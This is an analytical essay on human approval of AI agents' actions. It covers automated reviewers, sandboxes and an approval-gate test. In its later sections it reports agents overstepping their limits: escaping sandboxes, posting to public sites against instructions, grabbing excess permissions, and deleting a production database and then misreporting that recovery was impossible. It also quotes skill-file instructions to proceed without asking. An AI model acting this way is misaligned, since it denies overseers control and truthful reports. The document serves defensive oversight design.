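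The boundary between analysis and selection is a reasonable guess supported by modest evidence. The argument about the 199 hidden repairs is stronger because even a fully attentive expert can't weigh an option they never see.

### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice faced a version of this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The court limited organisations' ability to avoid this rule by having a person act on the machine's output.

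SCHUFA is a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and sends the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority declined to intervene, and OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

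The judges said that Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. They read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automatic. As for the effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The judges concluded that where a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

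Their main reason was practical. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain its refusal but couldn't, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The person refused would then get an explanation from neither. A score that counts as a decision is lawful only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented, and safeguards must accompany it. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case then returned to the court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether German law permitted the scoring.

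SCHUFA's defence closely resembles the claim that an agent merely recommends. The judgment makes that claim much less useful to a company whose agent assesses people. Suppose an agent screens 200 job applicants and recommends one, and a manager interviews that person and approves the hire. Nobody has considered the other 199 applicants, so their rejections were arguably automated decisions even though a human approved the hire. Those applicants were hidden from the manager, like the options that cost the organisation $10,000 in the database example, but they also have legal rights.

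The ruling covers only recommendations that use personal data and significantly affect individuals, so most of the 1,000 configuration changes fall outside it. The case also involved separate companies, and the gap that worried the judges existed because the bank lacked information that SCHUFA held. An organisation that runs its own agent both makes the decision and holds the records, so a court might see less need to treat the recommendation as a decision in itself.

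It is also hard to tell when a person "draws strongly" on a machine. A high approval rate doesn't show this, because careful and careless reviewers both approve nearly everything when most proposals are fine. Better evidence would be what the reviewer does when the recommendation is wrong, or what they would have decided without seeing the recommendation.

Other lawmakers have tried to specify what a person must contribute. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. This shifts the focus from whether a person was present to how much of the work the machine had already done.

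California's privacy regulator was more specific in the rules on automated decision-making technology that it finalised in 2025. They cover significant decisions about people, including decisions on jobs, loans and housing, when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the technology's output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager who sees one applicant out of 200 might know how to interpret the output and have the authority to change the decision, but still fail the review requirement. As adopted, the rules gave businesses already using such technology for these decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply.

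All of these laws could change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) that member states had agreed a negotiating position on amending EU data protection rules, including the GDPR. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the EU institutions will negotiate next, so the amendments are not yet law. An organisation relying on the British or Californian test should also check for amendments and guidance since 2025.

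### Moving human judgment earlier

If the recommendation settles much of the decision, an organisation can involve people before the agent searches, show them more of what it found, or ask for their own view before they see the agent's. These remedies address different parts of the problem, and some require far more resources than others.

The option that takes the least time is for a person to approve the goal and the criteria before the search begins. In the database example, an engineer who read "restore service without withdrawing features" might have changed it to "restore service at the lowest total cost, and treat withdrawing a feature as a cost". The agent would then have recommended the $2,000 repair. One such correction can improve hundreds of later recommendations. If the 1,000 weekly changes serve 40 standing goals, reviewing each goal for half an hour takes 20 hours a week, compared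 with 167 hours for reviewing every change.

The weakness is the same as with rules for sorting actions: people have to set the criteria before they see the cases. Nobody would think to forbid a repair that stops the errors by switching off error reporting until an agent proposed it. Agreeing the goal therefore works best as an addition to a later check, and preferably as something people revise when they see odd results. (Whether people refuse dangerous plans more reliably than dangerous single commands is a separate question, with experiments of its own.)

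Showing the rejected alternatives deals more directly with the 199 missing repairs. No engineer wants to read all of them, but a request for approval could include:

- how many options the agent tested and how many passed;
- the best option of each different kind, such as adding capacity, changing the code and waiting;
- the reason for rejecting each of these;
- the expected cost of doing nothing.

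In the example, the engineer would then see "return to the previous version, $2,000, rejected because it withdraws a feature" on the screen and could overrule the reason. If the extra reading takes five minutes per change, doing it for all 1,000 changes would add 83 hours a week, or the work of about two more reviewers. The extra reading makes more sense for changes where the options differ a lot in cost or risk.

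An agent that selects the alternatives can still steer the choice, for example by setting its favourite beside two obviously bad ones. A fixed rule would help, such as always showing the cheapest and the most easily reversed of the options that passed. A complete log of the search would let someone check later whether the agent had followed the rule. But more information doesn't guarantee better judgment. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that making automation's activity visible helped control room operators when the automation controlled individual components. It could not repeat the result for automation that took over whole procedures, the kind most like an AI agent.

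The most demanding remedy is for people to judge first. The engineer reads the evidence and writes down a diagnosis and a preferred repair before seeing the agent's. This restores the act of choosing that Onnasch and colleagues thought protected people's understanding. It also leaves a record of the engineer's first answer. If that answer was "withdraw the release" and the final decision was "add capacity", the organisation knows that the recommendation changed the outcome and can ask whether it should have. The record would also be much better evidence of human involvement than a click on Approve.

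Judging first needn't slow an urgent repair. In the AWS example, the agent takes about four minutes to reach a diagnosis, during which the engineer could form an independent one. The agent would hold back its answer until the engineer had entered something. With an outage costing $1,000 a minute, the organisation would want a short limit on that wait. For less urgent work, the constraint is mainly people's time. If an independent judgment takes 30 minutes, 20 major changes a week would need 10 hours, but all 1,000 would need 500, more than 12 people's full-time work.

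Someone therefore has to decide which changes need an engineer's own judgment before the agent's answer appears. Irons and colleagues would keep people closely involved when a task is uncertain, complex or high-stakes, when it depends on experience that nobody has written down, or when staff need to stay able to do it themselves. They consider automation better suited to routine tasks that must happen in very large numbers, and they accept that some of these will run with nobody looking at them. By these criteria, moving a busy payment database to a new design calls for the engineer's prior judgment. For the hundredth small increase in write capacity, it should be enough that someone has agreed what the increases are for and how much they may cost in total.

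## The case for letting agents act within limits under automated review

If people agree once on the purpose and total cost of many small changes, they don't have to inspect each one. Some developers would run most of an agent's work this way, with people setting the limits and handling exceptions, and an automated reviewer checking any action the limits don't freely allow.

The strongest argument for automated review is that some people bypass approval requests that interrupt them too often, and for them the realistic alternative to an automated reviewer is no review at all. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, switch to a mode with no enforced limits, while others write very broad standing approvals. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning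 with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent began with permission checks switched off.

Giving the job to a separate model also has advantages over telling the agent to be careful. Developers train an agent to finish its task, so it may treat a permission check as an obstacle. A reviewer only has to decide whether an action should go ahead. Developers can also test and improve the reviewer separately, for example by running it on a thousand known cases.

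### How the two systems work

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox, where by default it can read files, edit those in a designated folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. To act outside the sandbox, it sends a request to a second agent, which considers what the user asked for, the surroundings, the security policy and the likely impact. The second agent is meant to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as deleting data, exposing passwords or weakening security settings. It may allow a somewhat risky action if the user explicitly requested it.

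Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer, which approved them | 713 |
| Refused, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted someone. The sandbox settles 93% of the actions without involving the reviewer. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, since the proportions depend on the work and on how restrictive the sandbox is. The snapshot also doesn't measure how safe the system is, because the table would be the same if 20 of the reviewer's 713 approvals had been wrong.

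*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version, which sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier goes ahead without review. It covers reading and searching, which can't change anything, and actions that match the user's own narrow standing approvals (auto mode suspends very broad ones). Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since the user can inspect and undo them later. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

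The reviewer runs a quick first check that leans towards blocking, then a slower check that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Both compare the action with what the user asked for. By default, the reviewer treats only the project the user is working in as trusted, and an organisation can add its own servers and storage to that list. More than twenty standard rules cover actions such as mass deletion, switching off logs and releasing software to a live service. The reviewer is designed never to allow a few kinds of action, such as sending company secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do one of those has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

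In both systems, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try something safer. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full control of the whole account. The reviewer blocked this because the role went far beyond the request. A person is involved only if the agent asks for help or keeps running into refusals. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action, or shuts down if no user is present. Auto-review also stops the agent after repeated refusals.

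On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that the mode would soon be the default in most other Claude apps on those plans.

### What the safety tests found

Both companies have published catch rates, on different sets of harmful actions:

| Reviewer | Test | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 90.3% |
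| Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent following planted instructions | 99.3% |
| Auto-review | A hard set of monitoring cases | 96.1% |
| Auto mode | 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions | 83% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 94.3% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 93% |

The 83% is probably the most informative figure for an ordinary organisation, because the cases came from real work in which the agent was trying to help. But it is imprecise because the sample is small. The reviewer missed about 9 of the 52 cases, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer stopped only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000.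 Anthropic measured both figures on an earlier version and has since improved the system. In its later controlled study, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid human testers blocked 13.6%.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

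Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running in auto mode. That sounds like a triumph for the reviewer, but with no reviewer at all the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves. The effect of a reviewer was easier to see with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review cut successful attacks from 19% to about 6%. (OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.)

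At the organisation with 1,000 changes a week, an automated reviewer that catches 83% of harmful changes and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones would stop 8.3 of the 10 harmful changes and about 4 good ones. If three in seven refusals reached a person, as in OpenAI's snapshot, that person would review about five cases a week. This would take less than an hour, compared with 167 hours for reviewing every change.

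On the same invented costs as before, automated review is worth about $414 per proposal, before the small cost of running it. Careful human review with a 90% catch rate is worth $375. Automated review misses more but is worth more because it doesn't delay good changes. That would remain true as long as its catch rate stayed above about 75%.

That result depends on the catch rate carrying over from programming to changes in live systems, and neither developer promises that it will. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers rely on, and its earlier account said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review there. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. They say it doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides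 its intentions, and it never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

All 1,000 changes in the example affect live services, so Anthropic's advice would apply to at least the riskiest. The organisation could follow it by sending the 100 riskiest changes to people and the other 900 to software. When nobody checked the 900, 2.8 harmful changes a week went live, including 2 from that group. If an automated reviewer caught 83% of those 2, the total would fall to about 1.1. That is almost as good as having careful people review everything, and people would spend only 17 hours reviewing the riskiest 100. Automated review looks most useful for changes like the other 900, which nobody would otherwise check.

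### Autonomy that agents earn

The organisation would then want to know when it could safely move some of the 100 risky changes into the automated group. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, offers a principle for this. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out ten principles, ending with human oversight.

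Principle 10 starts from the claim that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. Approval in advance is one method among several, alongside live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. If an agent proves reliable, the organisation can relax its approval requirements, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should base the agent's level of autonomy on data about its performance instead of fixing it once.

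This resembles Microsoft's "graduated trust", but a few weeks without a detected problem are weak evidence of safety. Suppose the 1,000 weekly changes fall into 40 patterns of 25 each, so that people review 100 changes of each pattern in four weeks. If 1% of the changes in one pattern are harmful and reviewers catch 90% of the harmful ones, there is about a 41% chance that they will find nothing wrong in that time. If they catch only 14%, the chance is 87%. An organisation that relaxed approval after a month with no detected problems would therefore often be trusting a pattern that regularly causes damage.

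More evidence helps, especially evidence that doesn't depend on the approvers, such as incidents and later audits. But an agent's record also goes out of date. If the vendor replaces the underlying model, the old record describes a different system. And a year of safely raising request limits is weak evidence of how the agent would handle its first change to the login system. It makes more sense to let an agent earn autonomy for one kind of action at a time, and to withdraw it after a serious error or a major update.

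Auto mode fits the principle only partly. Anthropic made it the default based on tests across many users, so a new customer's agent starts with autonomy it hasn't earned on that customer's own systems. A defender could reply that a thousand users' experience is better evidence than one company's first month. That seems right for ordinary programming, where mistakes are similar across companies, but less convincing for a payment system that only one company has.

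People may also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Bengio and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which experienced users automatically approved actions more often but also interrupted the agent more often. This supports their view that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. They acknowledge that regulation has not caught up with autonomy that grows in this way. The companion report also leaves out one large risk, an agent that works as built but effectively pursues the wrong goals. Such an agent might have an excellent record until those goals affected something important.

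### Blocking danger and judging merit

An automated reviewer that is very good at stopping dangerous commands may still be poor at judging whether a proposal is a good idea. In the database example, the agent recommended adding capacity for $12,000 instead of making a $2,000 repair. Adding capacity destroys nothing, exposes nothing and does what the user asked, so a reviewer of the kind described above would have no reason to block it.

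*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgment of merit directly, using proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident in that judgment. The models had to pick the proposal that researcher scored higher.

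The best model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for experienced researchers. No other model, including the newer Claude Opus 5, did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that shared a prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs. A permission reviewer should compare an action with the user's request, but that comparison is a bad way to find out whether the request led to a good plan.

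The 77% human figure describes the clearest cases rather than a typical pair, since researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. One reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable did little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the people and Fable might do better with more time and better tools.

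Research proposals are also unusually hard to judge because nobody knows the right answer for months or years. But a test copy can show whether a database repair stops the errors, and software can measure the repair's cost. Given the right measurements, an automated reviewer could plausibly judge many of the 1,000 configuration changes well. TASTE is a better guide to decisions such as which database to build the company's next product on, because the benefits are far off and experts disagree about them.

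Mistakes of this kind can multiply. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a test from 1,099 real research proposals, warn that agents without a reliable first filter may spread flawed methods instead of speeding up good science. Similarly, agents in a business could propose, review and implement a mediocre plan without breaking any safety rules. Even capable models can produce work that isn't good enough. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models, including those two, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

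Under automated review, people would therefore still have to choose the goals and compare the major options, and they could do some of this in the hours saved on individual commands. In the running example, people save 150 hours a week by checking 100 changes instead of 1,000, and reviewing the standing goals would use only a small part of that time.

### Checking the automated reviewer

Someone also has to find out whether the reviewer works, and most customers depend on what the vendor publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic each use one of their own models to check another. Two models from the same company may share blind spots, and the reviewer would then tend to miss the mistakes the agent is most likely to make.

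An outside assessment of Anthropic gives some reason for caution. In its *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's own use of its models, Anthropic argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Its safeguards for that use include software that blocks actions and monitoring after the fact. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they believed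 that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They assessed the company's safeguards against misaligned models, so their doubts don't directly contradict auto mode's catch rates on commands. But those doubts do suggest that a customer who sees only published results may think too highly of a vendor's monitoring.

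A customer can collect some evidence itself. The organisation with 1,000 changes could write 100 harmful ones of the kinds it most fears, such as loosening the payment alarm, and test the reviewer on them in a copy of the system where nothing can take effect. If the reviewer stopped 90 of the 100, its true catch rate on such changes would probably be between 83% and 95%. If it stopped 40, the organisation would know not to rely on it for alarms, even if it performs well on deleted files.

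## Whether exploration can be kept free of consequences

Testing an automated reviewer on a copy of the system is safe only if nothing that happens in the copy can reach the real one. The case for requiring approval at implementation depends on the same assumption. If an agent's exploration affects something outside its workspace, the harm comes before anyone is asked to approve anything, so even a perfect approver could not prevent it.

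### How investigating can do harm

Suppose the agent investigating the database fault pastes an error message containing a customer's name into a web search. The agent has changed nothing, but whoever runs the search engine now has the name, and the organisation can't get it back. Read-only access doesn't prevent this, because anything an agent can read may also leak through its output, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a technical review of how to evaluate and run such agents.

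Tests can burden or alter a live system. A query that reads every row of a large table may slow the service for customers, even though it leaves the data unchanged. Trying a repair on the live database means implementing it early. An agent can also disturb other work on the same computers. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computer cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

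Experiments also use money and computing power. Suppose the agents test 200 options for each of the 1,000 weekly changes, and each test costs, say, 10 cents. Exploration then costs $20,000 a week, compared with $15,000 for having people review every change. An organisation could spend more on tests that nobody approved than on reviewing the results.

A draft submitted as a pull request to a public repository is no longer private, because anyone can read it while it waits for approval. In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of a research model that was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model got around its sandbox and opened a pull request on a public project, whose instructions called for one. Declining to merge the request would not have made the results private again. OpenAI wrote that earlier models would stop at such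 a restriction and return to the user, while this one often kept trying.

Rejecting an agent's final recommendation does not undo any of these effects, but some are more serious than others. An organisation can cap spending, and a slow query eventually ends, but disclosure is permanent. It is therefore the best reason to doubt that only implementation needs human approval.

A good recommendation is also poor evidence that the agent explored safely. Jarmak cites an experiment that planted risks in 328 tasks and ran each with 20 combinations of model and surrounding software. In 66% of the 6,560 runs, the agent finished the task but did something unsafe along the way. In only about 2%, it did something unsafe without finishing. Because the risks were planted, the 66% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. But an approver who saw only the finished result would have had little reason to suspect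 most of the unsafe runs.

### Three incidents

In another of Anthropic's internal cases, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the upload and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The two uploads differ in who can read the report, although they are similar operations and a user who had agreed to "share the report" might seem to have agreed to both. Anthropic's reviewer now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted before the upload runs.

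In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools, when the agent deleted his live production database. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The freeze existed only as an instruction to the agent. Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent had told him that he couldn't. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones.

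OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026 is more troubling because the boundary was technical and the agent's task was only to search for information. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the agent was supposed to work offline, using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filtering and sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but the model ran for another two and a half hours. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) report that the shutdown mechanism failed.

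In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, and hundreds joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, strengthened its sandboxes, and announced new controls on 18 August. After another escape in September, it wrote that its safety case (its argument that the work was safe) had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet".

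OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI no longer lets frontier models reach the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI now also has a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop output if it goes down itself. This failsafe is valuable because a stop mechanism is most likely to matter when something else has already broken. But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to detect a breach. If detection by monitoring again took 15 minutes, the model would still be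 online for that time, which is long enough to disclose something. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly presents sandboxes as one layer of defence alongside blocking safeguards and monitoring.

An agent that adjusts alarm settings is much less likely to break out of a sandbox than a frontier research model in training. Still, an organisation that buys a more persistent model may find that a limit had worked for years only because the earlier model never tried to get around it.

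### What the agent follows and what the environment enforces

Jarmak argues that an agent's authority, not its instructions, determines how much damage it can do. The relevant measure is the "blast radius", meaning everything that one mistake or compromise can reach before the agent needs a new authorisation. Adding "change nothing" to the instructions may make a bad action less likely, but it doesn't reduce the blast radius, because the agent can still take that action.

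Four common ways of keeping exploration separate from implementation differ mainly in what does the refusing:

| Method | What enforces it | What it can still let through |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, such as "change nothing" | Nothing, if the agent doesn't comply | Anything the agent's credentials allow |
| Read-only credentials | The database or cloud service | Disclosure, heavy queries, and writes with any other credential the agent finds |
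| Sandbox | The operating system and network filters | Anything that fits through a gap in the filters, and spending inside the sandbox |
| Separate branch or copy | The separation between the copy and the live system | Disclosure of real data in the copy, and changes to the live system if the agent can also log in there |

Working on a copy protects live data only if the agent cannot access the original. Jarmak describes an agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds in spring 2026. The backups would have looked separate on an architecture diagram, but the same credentials allowed a user to delete both them and the live database, so the owner could not recover them. This is one practitioner's account, but the same weakness is easy to check for elsewhere.

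An agent that can't delete a backup directly may still be able to take on an administrator's role, find a stored password, or ask another service to delete it. An organisation therefore has to trace what each credential could let the agent do, which takes much longer than listing the agent's tools.

Giving agents as little access as possible can backfire. Jarmak summarises one organisation's account of a year of using agents, in which very narrow permissions left the agents reasoning from incomplete information. Jarmak would set read and write permissions separately. The agent investigating the database could see the logs, settings and running version, but not change them. Once a person approved a repair, a temporary credential would permit that operation on that target and then expire. An organisation should still keep confidential data out of reach unless the agent needs it, since broad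 read access makes disclosure easier.

Jarmak suggests testing such a boundary in both directions. For the organisation with 1,000 weekly changes, the test might go like this:

- With its ordinary credential, the agent tries to loosen an alarm. The monitoring service must refuse.
- With the temporary credential for an approved change, the agent loosens that alarm. This must work.
- With the same temporary credential, the agent tries to delete the alarm or change a different one. The service must refuse.

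A pass applies only to the configuration tested, so the organisation should repeat the test whenever a role, permission or tool changes. The middle check is easy to forget, but if approved changes don't go through, engineers will probably give the agent a broader credential to get their work done.

### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

An organisation that relies on instructions also needs to know who writes them. Many agents load skills, which are reusable files of instructions for particular tasks that people copy widely. A team might tell its agent to ask before releasing software, then install a skill containing an instruction to release without asking.

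Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, measured how common this is. They started with 3.8 million skill files from public GitHub repositories and kept 1.53 million after removing exact copies, files in other languages and files that weren't skills. They searched these for 36 wording patterns, such as "without asking", and found 1.37 million matching passages, each a sentence, list item, table cell or line of code.

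A match alone is weak evidence, because "never push without confirmation" and "push without confirmation" share most of their words. Sanko therefore labelled or reviewed 2,097 passages by hand. A language model independently labelled 1,000 of them as a check. The researchers trained a classifier to label the rest, and it correctly labelled about 80% of 400 passages kept out of its training.

| | Loosens oversight | Tightens oversight |
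|---|---|---|
| Typical instruction | Proceed without asking the user | Wait for explicit approval before deploying |
| Share of distinct matching passages, from hand labels | 13.3% | 36.4% |
| Share of skills with at least one, from the classifier | 5.8% (about 88,000 skills) | 16.9% |

Instructions to tighten oversight are nearly three times as common as instructions to loosen it. But 70% of the loosening instructions apply unconditionally, though many could have been limited to, for example, automated tests. A third of them tell the agent to run a command with an option that suppresses permission prompts or something similar. Others tell it to skip confirmation or not to stop.

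Loosening is also more common where mistakes could do more damage. Among skills with similar amounts of oversight language, those that run shell commands, install software or use administrator rights had 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing a loosening instruction. They didn't have more tightening instructions to offset this. Sanko and Tian think most skill authors simply wanted a workflow to run without interruptions, which is presumably most tempting for tasks with many small commands.

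If 5.8% of skills loosen oversight, an organisation that installed 20 at random would have about a 70% chance of getting at least one that does. Real organisations don't choose at random, but a popular repository is no safer by this measure. Existing security scanners don't help much either. The better of the two that Sanko and Tian tested caught 46% of loosening instructions, and most of its warnings were about something else. When they asked the model behind that scanner specifically about oversight, it caught 61%, with far fewer false alarms. Half of all loosening instructions in circulation use just 960 wordings, few enough for a person to read.

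The counts are uncertain and probably too low. The researchers estimate that their 36 patterns found only about a third of loosening instructions and an even smaller share of tightening ones. Only one person did the human labelling. The larger limitation is that the study measured what the files contain, not how agents behave, so it can't show how many approvals agents skipped.

The study does help explain why it matters whether software enforces a checkpoint or the agent is only instructed to follow it. Sanko and Tian note that a skill can remove a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction. If the surrounding software enforces the checkpoint, a skill can at most point the agent to a workaround, such as an option that forces a command through. An agent without permission to release software can't release it, whatever skill it has loaded.

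### Showing that a refusal stops the action

An approval gate is also a boundary, and it may not stop the changes it is meant to stop. A reviewer may click Deny, and the log may record the refusal, while the change goes ahead by another route. Jarmak proposes that the organisation test the gate by choosing an action and following it through the execution records, from proposal to decision to any lasting change. If the gate works, a refused action leaves no change by any route, and an action edited after approval needs a new approval.

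The test should cover the ways gates break. Jarmak would switch off each component the gate depends on, let requests time out, reuse old approvals and try to run the action through other paths. The test should run in a contained environment, because if the gate fails in a live system, the change it was supposed to stop will take effect.

Jarmak's own approval queue failed. When components were missing, scripts could bypass the step that should have waited for a person. The system also didn't check how it built its commands, so the command that ran might not match the proposal the reviewer had read. In another of Jarmak's systems, the agent had to reproduce a fault before changing any code, but this rule stopped applying when one program was missing. Gates like these "fail open", meaning that a failure removes the restriction. OpenAI's new stop system is meant to do the reverse.

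These are one engineer's systems, and Jarmak is candid that the evidence on human gates is thin. Nobody knows how often gates fail like this in practice. The test is still worth running because it is cheap and a failure would undermine everything else. If only a share *s* of refusals actually stop the change, the number of harmful changes that go live each week under full review, with catch rate *c*, becomes

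10 × (1 − *c* × *s*)

With a 90% catch rate, the number rises from 1 to 1.45 if 5% of refusals don't take effect. The approval log would look the same in both cases, because it records what reviewers decided, not what happened to the service. To tell them apart, the organisation has to compare the refusals with the service's own records.

A refusal can also come too late. Suppose an agent asks to add database capacity and, while it waits, starts moving data, assuming the answer will be yes. A refusal an hour later stops the capacity increase but not the move. The organisation has to decide how much to pause while a request is pending, from the single action to the agent's whole task. Pausing the whole task is safer but can hold up harmless work, so pausing the action and anything that depends on it seems a sensible default.

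### When the boundary is real

The organisation could enforce the boundary between exploration and implementation for most of its 1,000 changes. Its agents would read live logs through a read-only account that cuts off long queries. They would test repairs on a copy of the system with invented customer data, no internet access and a fixed budget. The credential needed to make a change would exist only after the change was approved. If tests showed each of these limits held, people could reasonably ignore what the agents did while exploring and concentrate on the changes the agents recommended.

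Some exploration requires an agent to act outside the workspace, for example by searching the open web, trying a setting on real traffic or showing a draft to a supplier. It makes more sense to treat these actions as implementation, since they affect people or systems outside it before anyone approves the final recommendation. The organisation could approve a list of websites and the kinds of data that queries may contain, and have the agent ask a person about anything else.

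Checking the boundary also deserves more time than it usually seems to get. The sandbox was the main protection for the 93% of actions that ran unreviewed in OpenAI's snapshot. An engineer could spend one day a month trying to break the organisation's own sandbox. That would take about eight hours, less than half the time needed for one week's review of the riskiest 100 changes.

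## Whether people asked to approve catch dangerous actions

Even an approval gate that blocks every refused change can let harm through, because reviewers may approve harmful changes. The cost comparison for the organisation with 1,000 weekly changes used a catch rate of 90%, which was a guess about careful reviewers, and one of 14%, which came from an experiment.

### One dangerous command per session

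In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how often people refuse a clearly dangerous command when a coding agent asks permission to run it. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

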